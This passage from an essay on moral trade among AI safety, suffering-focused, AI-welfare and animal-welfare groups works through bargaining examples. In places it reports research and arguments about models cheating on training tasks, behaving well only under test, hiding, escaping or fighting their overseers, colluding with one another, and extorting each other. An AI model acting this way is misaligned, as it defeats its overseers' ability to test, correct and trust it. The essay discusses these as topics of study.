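However, each view added to a screen can only reduce the number of projects that pass, and somebody has to decide which views count. A milder rule would exclude only serious harms. If L and S each refused to fund anything that the other scored below −1 per unit, L would choose A2 and S would choose B2, and each would get 80 without negotiating. But they would have to know a good deal about each other's values and agree on what counts as serious without a common scale.

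L and S could also keep their bargain and apply the screen to the whole package. Suppose W has a favorite project worth 20 per unit to W and nothing to the others. If L and S spend 4 of their 20 units on it and divide the rest equally between A2 and B2, W's gain of 80 offsets its loss of 80. L and S each get 64, which is less than they would get by ignoring W but slightly more than they would get from C.

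## What each group can offer the others

Supporters of AI safety could offer one another technical skill, research money, protections for AI systems and animals, and a willingness to drop advocacy that others find harmful. The groups already give one another much of this without a bargain, so there is room for trade only in what a group would not provide if it considered just its own goals.

### Safeguards that alignment researchers can add cheaply

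People first took up s-risks because of how bad they would be, not because anyone had found a good way to reduce them. The field drew people who shared certain values, and few of them knew much about building AI systems. They also faced the awkward problem of forecasting what the world would look like long after advanced AI arrived.

Influencing the AI systems themselves avoids part of this problem, since an agent keeps pursuing its goals in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Alignment researchers are best placed to do this. They could design a system's goals so that a small error can't make them close to the worst possible goals, and find out which kinds of training produce spite or sadism. They could also avoid building systems with little to lose. An AI that cares only about paperclips sees an empty universe and a human utopia as about equally worthless, so it might take reckless gambles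 when it bargains.

Supporters of moral trade say that alignment researchers have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks. Comparative advantage depends on what people give up to do a job as well as on how good they are at it. An alignment researcher could be the best in the world at designing safeguards against s-risks and still do more good by working on something else. The argument is strongest where the safeguard takes almost no extra work.

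Suppose Ada, an alignment researcher, could add a check for spiteful behavior to an experiment she is already running. It would take two days, but she thinks it is worth only one day of her time, so she skips it. Ben, who works on s-risks, would give 20 days of his time to have it done but doesn't know how to run the experiment. He could spend five days writing an analysis of how negotiations between AI systems break down. The analysis is worth ten days to Ada but only three to Ben, so he doesn't write it. If they agree to do both, Ada spends two days for results worth 11 days to her, and Ben spends five for results worth 23 to him. If Ada had valued the check at three days, Ben would have written the analysis in return for work she would have done anyway.

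People who urge alignment researchers to work on s-risks seldom offer them anything in return. They appeal instead to uncertainty about one's own values, to the principle that we should help others a great deal when doing so requires little sacrifice, or to responsibility, all of which a researcher can accept without making a trade. The argument from responsibility is that parents who want many children should take reasonable care that none of them will be predictably miserable, and that people who want a vast future may have a similar duty to those who will live in it.

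The same people argue that alignment and s-risk work should be judged together. Alignment work probably makes some s-risks more likely and others less likely, and companies would keep trying to align their systems even if every altruistic researcher quit. The net effect of alignment work on s-risks is therefore uncertain, and probably much smaller than the effect of safeguards aimed directly at s-risks. If so, a community that does both kinds of work can expect s-risks to fall overall, and suffering-focused people would have less reason to object to alignment work.

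The skills gap has narrowed since people first made this argument. The Center on Long-Term Risk now runs its own experiments on language models. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes the Center's part in discovering emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow examples of bad behavior becomes malicious much more generally. The Center also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which trainers openly ask for the bad behavior in the training prompt, making the model less likely to adopt it as a general trait. Anthropic found that the method works against the misalignment that arises when models learn to cheat on their training tasks.

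The Center studies malicious personas because it worries about them, especially because of s-risks. OpenAI and Anthropic followed up on its findings for their own reasons, since neither wants to sell a malicious chatbot. Their agreement was productive, but there is no record of a swap like Ada and Ben's.

The Center on Long-Term Risk does not control how companies train their most advanced models. Its *2025 Plans* acknowledges that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depend on the safety community, the leading AI companies and government AI safety institutes. Alignment researchers inside those companies can therefore offer the Center access as well as skill.

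### What the Center on Long-Term Risk wants from AI companies

The other main line of research at the Center on Long-Term Risk is conflict between AI systems. Such systems may be able to make binding commitments, for example by creating successors that must follow instructions others can inspect. In an example the Center published in April 2026, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can see what the other has done. The demands total 120%, and neither successor can back down.

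The Center hopes to prevent the resulting wars with safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, the two systems could agree to simulate a war if talks fail, and to abide by the result. Suppose a real war would destroy half of the resource and give each side an even chance of taking the rest. Each could then expect 25% of the original resource. A simulated war destroys nothing, so each could expect 50%. Neither has to lower its demands, and they don't have to agree on what would be fair.

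Another method is to give an AI a surrogate goal, a new, harmless goal that it cares about slightly more than its original one. Someone who wants to extort the AI will then threaten the new goal instead, and carrying out that threat does much less damage. The AI makes the same concessions as before, so it becomes no easier to exploit. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea while working there in 2016, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of alignment research, independently considered something similar, which is some evidence that the idea appeals beyond suffering-focused circles.

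Advanced AI systems may well adopt such methods without help. The Center worries that early systems or their developers will rule them out by accident, and it wants companies to keep the option open where this is easy. One suggestion is to include good explanations of the methods in training data.

The drawbacks of another of the Center's examples are harder to assess. A company might forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, the surviving AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. The company could allow an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. The Center thinks this would add minimal risk of misalignment. But the AI would have to judge whether the exception applied, and an alignment researcher who fears loopholes might consider that a serious drawback.

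Here the Center might need to offer something in return. It already publishes much of its research on malicious personas for anyone to use, so that work would be hard to trade. Withholding safety findings to get better terms would also look uncomfortably like a threat. The Center could instead offer its researchers' time for problems it would not otherwise work on, but it doesn't have much to spare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes progress on this agenda as held back by very limited capacity.

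The Center discussed its proposals with outsiders at a workshop in February 2026 and has since begun testing whether models endorse commitments that would unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans* (DiGiovanni, 2026) still lists inattention at the leading AI companies among what could make matters worse. There is no record of a company granting one of the Center's requests as part of an exchange.

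### Money for research on cooperation

Suffering-focused funders can also pay for work that other groups value. The best-known possible example is the $15 million that created the Cooperative AI Foundation. Macroscopic Ventures, then called the Center on Emerging Risk Research, committed the money in May 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*.

The grant brought together people with quite different concerns. An early list of the Cooperative AI Foundation's prospective trustees included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The foundation gave its first major grant, $500,000, to a Carnegie Mellon laboratory that develops game theory for advanced AI agents. Macroscopic Ventures gave the laboratory another $3 million directly.

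The funder gave up whatever else $18 million could have bought, such as narrower research on s-risks, but it was funding its own priorities rather than making a trade. The funder and the recipients may not even have held different values, since the EA Forum describes the funder's aim as improving the quality of life of future generations.

Some of the Cooperative AI Foundation's later grants are more relevant to suffering-focused people. It supports a project led by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University to measure how well AI systems can coerce others. It has also helped fund the Center on Long-Term Risk's research on spite, which is testing whether training a model on zero-sum games gives it the goal of making others lose. A spiteful AI would be dangerous by almost anyone's values, so the foundation had good reason to fund this research without being offered anything in return.

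A suffering-focused funder could still pay for general safety research in exchange for more work on threats. A longtermist might prefer research on AI systems that are indifferent to humans, because these seem a more likely cause of extinction. But money alone won't buy much from the largest funders. An extra $1 million would increase Coefficient Giving's 2026 spending on AI safety by at most 0.1%. A suffering-focused group may get further by offering skilled people or approaching smaller funders.

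### Protections for AI systems

Welfare-focused people who think AI systems may be sentient want companies to treat these systems with some care, while safety researchers want to test, restrict and retrain them. Long, Sebo and Sims examined this conflict in a 2025 paper, *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, treats the tension they identified as the field's sharpest new idea. Many standard safety practices would be ethically troubling if AI systems had interests. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of tests that deceive a model about its situation. In *AI Welfare Risks*, Moret adds that reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) and restrictions on behavior could both harm AI systems that have welfare.

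Robert Long, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, also wrote *Understand, align, cooperate*, an essay that describes the two fields as allies. Long accepts that there are real tensions but thinks many of the best measures protect both humans and AI systems. If we can't understand what a model is thinking, we can't tell whether it is plotting or whether it is suffering. If its goals differ from ours, it may be dangerous to us, and our control over it may frustrate its desires. If an AI that isn't fully aligned has no way to cooperate with us, it may conclude that it has to hide, escape or fight, which would push us toward harsher controls.

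Where Long is right, neither side has to offer the other anything in return. Safety researchers already have reasons to develop tools that reveal what is happening inside a model. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* extends the argument to welfare-like states in language models, which it treats as relevant to safety whether or not the models are conscious. AI welfare advocates also have a reason to support safety work. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* recounts a suggestion by Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, that an AI takeover could be even worse for the welfare of AI systems.

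*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, also recorded more pessimistic views. Some respondents thought concerns about safety and welfare were likely to conflict. Another view was that humans, given their record, probably won't make sacrifices to grant AI systems rights unless humans benefit too. On this view, advocates should look for rights that also make people safer. For example, an AI that can own property and enforce contracts has something to lose by fighting humans.

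The following made-up choice shows when safety and welfare supporters would need to bargain. A company can release one of three designs.

| Design | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Reduction in AI suffering if there is no takeover |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% |
| Y | 75% | 70% |
| Z | 88% | 60% |

Safety supporters want X, while welfare supporters want Y if they look only at the last column. If each side has an even chance of getting its way, safety supporters can expect an 82.5% chance of avoiding a takeover and welfare supporters can expect a 45% reduction in suffering. Both should accept Z instead.

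But if Shulman's concern is justified and a takeover would eliminate the whole reduction, welfare supporters should multiply the two columns, which gives 18% for X, 52.5% for Y and 52.8% for Z. They would then choose Z without any bargain, although safety supporters would still have to give up two points of safety for it.

Safety teams and welfare advocates have a real conflict over deceptive testing, which they might be able to settle with a deal. A model that knows it is being tested can behave well just for the test, so safety teams can't always be honest with it. They could agree to deceive models only when honesty would ruin the test, and to keep their word to them otherwise. In return, welfare advocates could accept the remaining deception. Safety teams would give up some convenience, and advocates would tolerate a practice that they think might wrong someone.

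Companies also have to decide what to tell a model about itself. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave, expresses uncertainty about whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally. Mustafa Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, objects that an AI trained this way may come to expect rights and become impossible to control. The forum post *Sympathy for the model or welfare concerns as takeover risk* accepts Anthropic studying AI welfare but warns that putting such questions in the constitution could make Claude more selfish.

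The forum author and a welfare advocate might be able to agree on a trade in which Anthropic expands its welfare research and removes the disputed passages from the constitution. The advocate would lose some openness toward Claude, which could matter a lot if Claude turned out to be conscious. A trade with Suleyman would be much harder to reach, because someone who is sure that AI systems feel nothing has little reason to see welfare research as a reasonable concession and may regard it as part of the danger.

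A newer conflict is over how AI systems treat each other. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five leading models show consideration for other models' welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 generally showed the most. It was the most likely to support a subordinate AI that expressed distress and, when designing experiments on other models, to include protections such as a way to leave an interaction. It was more considerate when it had to give up less to help.

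Welfare advocates may welcome models that care about each other, but Cassel and colleagues warn that such models could also be more willing to help each other misbehave. Human researchers could instead give models a way out of distressing interactions, which would protect them to some extent without relying on their loyalty to each other. Safety supporters might accept this if welfare advocates stopped asking for models that look after one another.

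Eleos AI Research's *Research priorities for AI welfare* includes practical welfare measures and frameworks for cooperation between humans and AI systems, so Eleos could help draft such terms. There is no record of safety and welfare supporters making any of these deals.

### Concern for animals

Animal advocates have an interest in how AI turns out because, if advanced AI is only years away, it may affect animals more than anything campaigns achieve before then. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum have debated whether AI that goes well for humans has at least a 70% chance of going well for animals too. Someone who says yes could still think there is up to a 30% chance that such AI doesn't go well for animals, for example because factory farms spread into space.

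Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well for humans, and if it does, a 70% chance of going well for animals. If animals do badly whenever humans do, the overall chance of a good outcome for animals is 56%. Raising the 80% to 81% would add 0.7 percentage points to that chance, and raising the 70% to 71% would add 0.8. An animal advocate would therefore have good reason to support alignment as well as work aimed specifically at animals.

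The assumption that animals do badly whenever humans do may be wrong. An AI that killed all humans might end factory farming, so animal advocates who focus on farms may care less about preventing this than the calculation suggests. Safety supporters would have to offer these advocates something in return for their help.

One possible offer is for an AI company to add concern for animals to the guidelines that shape its model's behavior. The company could then test whether the model's advice accounts for the birds' welfare when a user asks for help designing a chicken farm. The writing and testing would take little effort. The larger drawback could be political, because AI safety needs the cooperation of government officials and developers who eat meat and see nothing wrong with farming animals, and some of them might resent a model that seemed to take sides.

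Animal advocates and technical safety researchers might both accept a modest trade. Researchers could support training models to mention serious harm to animals where it is relevant, while still answering the question and not lecturing. In exchange, animal advocates could campaign for stronger safety rules. Many advocates have years of experience getting reluctant companies to change their practices, which technical researchers usually lack.

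Some safety supporters need no such incentive. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already pays for animal welfare work, partly for longtermist reasons, which makes it an ally of animal advocates. A trade would require a donor who doubts those reasons, or who doesn't care about animals, to support the work in return for something else. Individuals could make smaller deals like Victoria and Paul's. For example, a safety researcher could give up meat in return for a vegetarian's donation to alignment research. There is no record of an exchange at either scale.

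### Restraint

A group can also offer to stop doing something. Suffering-focused people could avoid campaigning against space settlement, and longtermists could avoid promoting settlement that lacks safeguards against suffering. If the two campaigns would mostly have canceled each other out, both sides give up very little. The communication guidelines from the 2019 agreement are the main documented example of restraint between these groups.

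Staff at the Effective Altruism Foundation also narrowed their definition of s-risks after complaints that it put people off. Under the old definition, a galaxy-wide utopia in which people sometimes had headaches could count as an s-risk, which seemed to imply that someone ought to prevent such a utopia. The new definition covers only suffering that is significant compared with the amount we should expect in the future. Suffering-focused people gave up almost nothing by making this change, and it removed a needless insult to longtermists. However, the staff were responding to feedback, not making an explicit trade.

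Public debate in 2026 has been much less restrained. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) warned that utilitarians at AI companies dream of a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Someone who believes this has a strong reason not to keep quiet, because the warning might save everyone's life. Hendrycks would presumably want the people he criticizes to change their conduct before he dropped the subject. They could, for example, publicly commit to keeping humans in control and accept outside checks on whether they do.

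AI welfare advocates could offer not to campaign for legal personhood for AI systems while the safety problems remain unsolved. They would give up little by doing so if they think the evidence for AI consciousness is still weak. But some American states have already moved to ban AI personhood, so opponents of personhood there may see no need to offer anything in return. Those opponents might still agree to give such bans an expiry date, so that legislators have to look at the evidence again.

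## How the terms of a bargain are set

What a group gets from a bargain depends heavily on what would happen if the talks failed. Either side can refuse a deal, so neither has reason to accept one that leaves it worse off than no deal.

Suppose two funders are considering a dozen possible agreements. They can cross out every agreement that either of them rates below the no-deal outcome, and every agreement for which another is better for one side and no worse for the other. The remaining agreements form the range of acceptable deals, and the two funders want opposite ends of it. Ord calls a party's gain over the no-deal outcome its moral surplus, and warns that the parties may lose much of the possible surplus through the way they negotiate.

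### Lotteries and side payments

Sometimes no terms seem acceptable to both sides. Ord's two people with separate Sunday projects could solve this by alternating Sundays, but not if they have only one.

Suppose Nora and Tom each value an afternoon of working separately at 10. If both work on Nora's project, the result is worth 16 to Nora and 9 to Tom. If both work on Tom's, it is worth 9 to Nora and 16 to Tom. Each would refuse to join the other's project, because working separately is worth more to them.

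Ord's first solution is a lottery. If they toss a coin and both work on the winner's project, each can expect 12.5. Uneven odds also work, since both expect more than 10 as long as Nora's chance of winning is between one in seven and six in seven.

The other solution is a side payment. They both work on Tom's project, and Tom redirects some of his charitable giving to a charity that Nora chooses. Suppose each $100 he moves is a loss of 1 by his values and a gain of 2 by hers. If he moves $200, Nora gets 13 and Tom gets 14, so both do better than with the coin. Side payments also do better in the case Ord draws, and he expects exceptions in that setup only if the value of each extra dollar changes a lot as the payment grows.

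Side payments probably also suit foundations better than lotteries do. A grant budget is easy to divide, whereas a board that lost a coin toss would have to explain why it was putting its whole effort into its second choice. A lottery is more useful when the project can't be divided and neither side has money to spare.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Once the parties know the range of acceptable deals, they still have to choose one. Tomasik points out that many divisions are stable once both sides expect them. If one side firmly demands a certain share, the other can only take what is left or ruin the deal.

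The best-known way to choose a deal comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). The Nash bargaining solution is the acceptable deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the no-deal outcome. If a deal is worth *u*₁ and *u*₂ to the parties, and the no-deal outcome is worth *d*₁ and *d*₂, this product is (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without using money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which he values at 8, for a pen, a toy and a knife, which he values at 20. Jack values what he gives up at 4 and what he receives at 9. Bill therefore gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Multiplied together, their gains come to 60, and no other swap gives a higher product.

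Bill didn't necessarily do better than Jack, because their numbers, like L's and S's, are on separate scales. If we multiplied all of Jack's numbers by 1,000, every product would be 1,000 times as large, so the same swap would still have the largest product. Adding a constant to all his numbers would make no difference either, because the rule uses only gains.

At the Nash solution, no small change to the deal can raise one party's gain by a larger percentage than it reduces the other's. These percentages are the same whatever units each party uses to measure its gain, so funders with very different moral views can apply the rule without agreeing on how one side's good compares with the other's.

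Nash derived the rule from three conditions, besides the freedom to choose each party's scale. The parties shouldn't settle on a deal if another would be better for both. If they would choose a deal from a list, they should still choose it when some of the other deals are no longer available. And if both parties are in the same situation, they should gain equally.

Other conditions lead to other rules. Nash also assumes that the parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Real funders don't meet these assumptions, so his solution is more useful as a benchmark than as a prediction.

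### Why compromise follows power

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, the philosophers Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply Nash's rule to one person torn between moral theories. They note that a party with little to gain from agreement is in a stronger position, because the rule compares gains in percentage terms and a small gain is easy to increase by a large percentage.

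Tomasik argues that a compromise has to reflect each side's power. In a contest that one side will win outright, what each side can expect without a deal depends on its chance of winning, which may be roughly proportional to its money, political influence, technology and potential for growth. A side offered less than that chance is worth would do better to keep fighting.

Tomasik works this out for the race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, giving the ecologists an 80% chance of winning. Continuing the race is then worth 80 to the ecologists and 20 to the welfarists. On Tomasik's assumed curve of possible compromises, the Nash solution gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. With even chances, the same curve would give them about 63 and 61. The welfarists gain from compromise in both cases, but their payoff as the weaker side is only a little over half what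 it would be with even chances.

Tomasik admits that this conflicts with the idea that everyone deserves an equal say, but he sees no way to avoid it. Even if people give every being equal weight in their own values, they can't make a stronger party accept less than it could get alone.

Current budgets may understate a group's bargaining power, though. Tomasik expects concern for wild animals to grow, so he would not settle early for small concessions. But waiting is risky. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value was below that.

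A weak party may also control something the strong one wants. In the contest between paperclips and staples, suppose the staple side has a one-third chance of winning, and only it can make staples with paperclips inside them. It can offer to make these in return for more than a third of the resources. Rare expertise could give a small organization similar leverage.

### When one funder has nine times the money

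In the earlier example, the longtermist funder L and the suffering-focused funder S had equal budgets, and each could get 80 from a simple swap. Now suppose L has 18 units of money and S has 2. A unit of money spent on project A is still worth 10 to L and −8 to S. A unit spent on A2 is worth 9 to L and −1 to S, on B −8 to L and 10 to S, on B2 −1 to L and 9 to S, and on C 3 to each.

| Package | Value to L | Value to S | L's gain | S's gain | Product of gains |
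|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal: 18 to A, 2 to B | 164 | −124 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 to A2, 2 to B2 | 160 | 0 | −4 | 124 | L refuses |
| 18.4 to A2, 1.6 to B2 | 164 | −4 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| 19 to A2, 1 to B2 | 170 | −10 | 6 | 114 | 684 |
| 20 to A2 | 180 | −20 | 16 | 104 | 1,664 |
| 1 to A, 19 to A2 | 181 | −27 | 17 | 97 | 1,649 |
| 20 to C (screening) | 60 | 60 | −104 | 184 | L refuses |

The straightforward swap fails because L would lose 18 (1 on each of its 18 units), while S's switch from B to B2 would save L only 14 (7 on each of 2 units).

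S can make up the difference with a side payment. Each unit that S moves from B2 to A2 is worth 10 to L, so L breaks even when S moves 0.4 units and gains if S moves more. In the Nash solution, S goes much further and puts its whole budget into L's shelters. S gets nothing for its own favorite cause, but L builds the version of the shelters that S can almost tolerate, and S ends up at −20 instead of −124.

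L could push for even more. S would still be no worse off than with no deal if nearly 15 of the 20 units went to the original shelters, which would give L about 195. The Nash solution is well short of that because moving one more unit from A2 to A would raise L's gain by 6.3% but cut S's by 6.7%.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also use a weighted version of the rule, in which they raise each gain to a power that reflects how much a person believes the corresponding theory. Using budget shares as the weights for L and S would count L's wealth twice, because budgets already affect the no-deal outcome. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, L would get about 192 and S about −102, leaving S not much better off than without a deal.

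Screening would be far better for S than any of the above, since spending everything on C gives each funder 60. But L would reject it, because L gets 164 by acting independently. S wouldn't benefit from being the only one to follow the screen either, since it would get −138 if L kept funding A.

Screening gives each moral view a veto, however little money its supporters have, while bargaining weights views by their supporters' resources. The weaker party may therefore do no better from trade than from screening. A small suffering-focused funder would do best to persuade a large one to adopt a screen on principle, and to bargain only if that fails.

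The parties could also bargain before they know who will be weaker. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that deals made in shared ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining power. Suppose L and S don't yet know which of them will have 18 units and which will have 2, and think either outcome equally likely. Without a deal, each can expect (164 − 124) ÷ 2 = 20. Both would agree now to divide the total equally between A2 and B2, which guarantees each 80.

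Something like this ignorance exists today, since nobody knows which values will guide the new money from Anthropic. But whoever turned out to be rich would then regret the deal. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) nevertheless argues that waiting for more knowledge could make some mutually beneficial deals impossible. It proposes limiting how much of their future resources people can stake, and letting them cancel deals that clearly rested on a misunderstanding.

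### Exaggerated convictions

The Nash solution depends on how much each party would gain, so each has a reason to understate its gain. Suppose L says that A2 is worth only 8 per unit to it, when the true figure is 9. If S believes this, the Nash solution puts about 8.4 units into A and 11.6 into A2. L then gets about 188 by its true values instead of 180, and S falls from −20 to −79, losing more than half of its gain.

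S could reply in kind by claiming that it hardly prefers A2 to A. If both exaggerate enough, they may conclude that no acceptable deal exists and go back to funding A and B.

Nash rules out this problem by assuming full knowledge. Funders lack that knowledge, so they have to rely on evidence, such as what the other party paid for before it had a reason to bargain. If L has often accepted compromises like A2, S should doubt that they have suddenly become painful.

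### Harmful plans made for sale

A party can also change what it plans to do. Ord's example is someone who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Similarly, S could announce a campaign against space settlement that it would never have run, then offer to cancel it.

Ord replies that such incentives could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but are unlikely to make it harmful overall. People would stop offering to pay if they came to believe it was making things worse.

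Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, chemical plants in developing countries could earn emission credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that they produce as a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it, so some of the credited reductions may not have been real. Since each credit let its buyer emit more elsewhere, crediting a plant for destroying gas it had produced only to earn credits could increase total emissions.

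*Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) eventually banned the use of these credits in the EU's carbon market from January 2013, with a short transition period. One reason was that the high profits from destroying HFC-23 encouraged plants to keep making HCFC-22 at the maximum level the rules allowed. The European Commission also objected to distorted competition and thought the host countries could pay for such cheap reductions themselves.

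This supports Ord's prediction that buyers will withdraw, but it also shows how much can go wrong before they do. The Commission had production records and a single market it could close to the credits, whereas a funder that pays a rival to drop a campaign may never find out whether the campaign was real.

As a remedy, Schneider proposed a stricter benchmark for how much gas a plant would have produced anyway. Funders could similarly treat last year's grants as the no-deal outcome and refuse to pay for cancelling anything newer. This rule would sometimes be unfair to a group whose plans had changed for honest reasons, but it would make inventing a harmful project much less profitable.

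### Threats

Someone who adopts a harmful plan in order to be paid to drop it hopes the buyer will think the plan is sincere. A threat works even when the victim knows that the threatener doesn't want to carry it out. Ord's reply is less helpful against threats, because the threatener moves first and the victim may find paying better than refusing.

Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other without its consent, which excludes threats. L's ordinary work already harms S by S's values, so L and S fall outside those cases. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extends the theory to situations that can involve threats.

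Suppose S threatens to spend its 2 units on project D, a campaign to wreck L's other work. Each unit spent on D reduces L's payoff by 100 and does S no good. If the talks fail, L gets 180 − 200 = −20 and S gets −144. With this as the no-deal outcome, the Nash solution puts 16.2 units into A2 and 3.8 into B2, giving L 142 and S 18. S gets 38 more than in the honest bargain. L gets less than the 164 it would have had if the two had never talked.

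Under Nash's rule, the threat gets S no more than the honest bargain would unless each unit of D harms L by more than 62, over six times what L gains from a unit of A. Few campaigns by a small funder could do that much damage.

Advanced technology might make such threats much easier to make in the future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that moral trade between groups with different values is one of the more realistic routes to a very good future, but that threats could cancel the gains. On some views, bad things matter more than good ones or take far fewer resources to create. Suppose 99% of resources go to good things and 1% to carrying out threats. If a unit of the bad matters as much as a unit of the good, the total value is 99 − 1 = 98. If it matters 100 times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, and the future is worse than nothing.

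Suffering-focused people are therefore especially vulnerable to threats. Successful extortion could also harm them badly even if nobody carried out a threat, because their resources would go to whoever was most willing to make one. Forethought thinks the groups might not agree on a stable legal system to prevent this, but considers preventing such threats worth considerable sacrifice.

The terms of a bargain between today's funders also depend on each side's power and on what would happen without a deal. These funders don't face the prospect of losing most of the value of the future, because no foundation can turn 1% of the world's resources into suffering. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make ironclad contracts possible. Such contracts would help people keep their promises, but similar technology could make threats more believable. A foundation's board can't bind itself nearly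 as firmly, and its staff might refuse to carry out a plan whose only purpose was to cause harm.

Reputation should also help deter extortion. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni assumes that each party can commit in advance to what it would do if talks failed, but he leaves out reputation by considering only two AI agents at a time. AI safety funders work in a small field and depend on the same researchers and advisers for years, so a funder that extorted one partner could expect the others to hear about it.

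Milder pressure is a more realistic danger. A foundation that provides half of a charity's income could say it will withdraw the money unless the charity drops an unrelated campaign. This is a threat if the foundation thinks the grant is worthwhile and would end it only to force a concession, but an ordinary bargain if it would have ended the grant anyway and is offering to continue it on new terms. The foundation's letter to the charity might be exactly the same in either case.

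## What makes a promise between funders credible

Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust that matter when one funder offers another a deal. Factual trust is confidence that the other party will do what it promised. Counterfactual trust is confidence that it would not have done so without the deal. Ord considers a lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade.

Both problems are mild in ordinary trade, because a shopper can look at the apples before paying and the greengrocer wouldn't have given them away. But Victoria can't watch Paul eat every meal, and he might have been about to give up meat anyway. Ord notes that counterfactual trust is hard even in ordinary trade between friends, because friends often want to help each other for nothing. AI safety funders are in much the same position, since the more S already cares about L's goals, the more likely S would have made its concession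 for free.

### The temptation to break a deal

In the earlier example with equal budgets, L agrees to fund the modified shelters (A2) instead of A, and S agrees to fund B2 instead of B. Either could quietly go back to its first choice while the other kept to the agreement.

| | S keeps the deal | S breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| L keeps the deal | L 80, S 80 | L 10, S 90 |
| L breaks the deal | L 90, S 10 | L 20, S 20 |

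This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever S does, L gets 10 more by breaking the deal, and the same is true for S. But if both break it, they end up with 20 each instead of 80.

When Pelc asked Americans what might put them off a deal to redirect political donations, the specific worry they chose most often was that the other person wouldn't keep to it. Pelc's model of such deals implies that people with stronger convictions have more to gain from cheating, because they value each dollar they secretly send to their own side more highly.

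### How repetition helps

Ord points out that if the parties can check on each other and call off the deal, they are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of unknown length. Each then has a reason to cooperate now to keep the arrangement going.

How strong that reason is depends on the weight a funder gives to the next round compared with this one. Call this weight *w*. If *w* is 0.9, a gain of 10 next year counts as 9 today. Let L and S repeat their deal every year, and let either of them end it for good after catching the other in a breach. L can have 80 every year, or 90 once and 20 every year after that. Keeping the deal pays when

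80 ÷ (1 − *w*) ≥ 90 + 20*w* ÷ (1 − *w*),

which simplifies to *w* ≥ 1/7, or about 0.14. Even a very impatient funder should keep its word.

However, this assumes that S notices the breach at once. S can't learn much from results, because nobody will know for a long time whether the shelters made a future society less cruel. If S doesn't notice the breach for three rounds, L collects 90 three times before its payoff falls to 20. The condition becomes *w*³ ≥ 1/7, so *w* must be at least about 0.52.

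Unequal budgets make the larger funder less reliable than the smaller one. When L had 18 units and S had 2, the Nash solution put all the money into A2. L gives up 18 in that deal and gains 34 from S's change, so L needs a weight of at least 18/34, or 0.53, even if S would notice a breach immediately. S gives up 22 and gains 126, so it needs a weight of only 22/126, or 0.17.

Expecting transformative AI soon, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, lowers the weight every funder gives the next round, because that round may never happen. A funder who is otherwise perfectly patient, but who sees a 50% chance each year that AI will make further grants pointless, has a weight of 0.5. That is easily high enough to make a promise credible if breaches come to light at once, but slightly too low if they stay hidden for three years. If the funder also thinks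 any grants next year will matter only half as much as this year's, the weight falls to 0.25.

A known end date makes a promise between funders less credible. Both funders would break the deal in the last round, since they would have no future cooperation to protect. Knowing this, they have no reason to keep it in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Funders who are unsure when AI will arrive can avoid this problem if they think enough rounds probably remain.

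### When nobody would find out

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, may be hard to trust as partners. Ord remarks that if nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it wouldn't harm anyone's reputation, keeping it would be wrong under most forms of consequentialism. By L's values, breaking the deal does 10 more units of good than keeping it. A partner who thinks breaking promises is forbidden regardless of the results would be safer.

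In *Integrity for consequentialists*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives consequentialists a reason to keep their promises. He chooses the action whose consequences he likes best, but he judges each action as if choosing it caused everyone to know he is the kind of person who would choose it. If L follows this rule, then when it considers cheating, it has to imagine that S knew from the start that L would cheat. S would then have refused the deal, and L would have got 20. L therefore compares the 80 it gets from keeping the deal with 20, not with the 90 it would get from cheating.

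Christiano knows that his choices don't affect the past. He argues that other people's expectations of him come from his past conduct, his reputation, their experience of similar people and their reading of his character. Each of these gives him some reason to be trustworthy, and he thinks that together they justify acting roughly as if his choices did affect the past.

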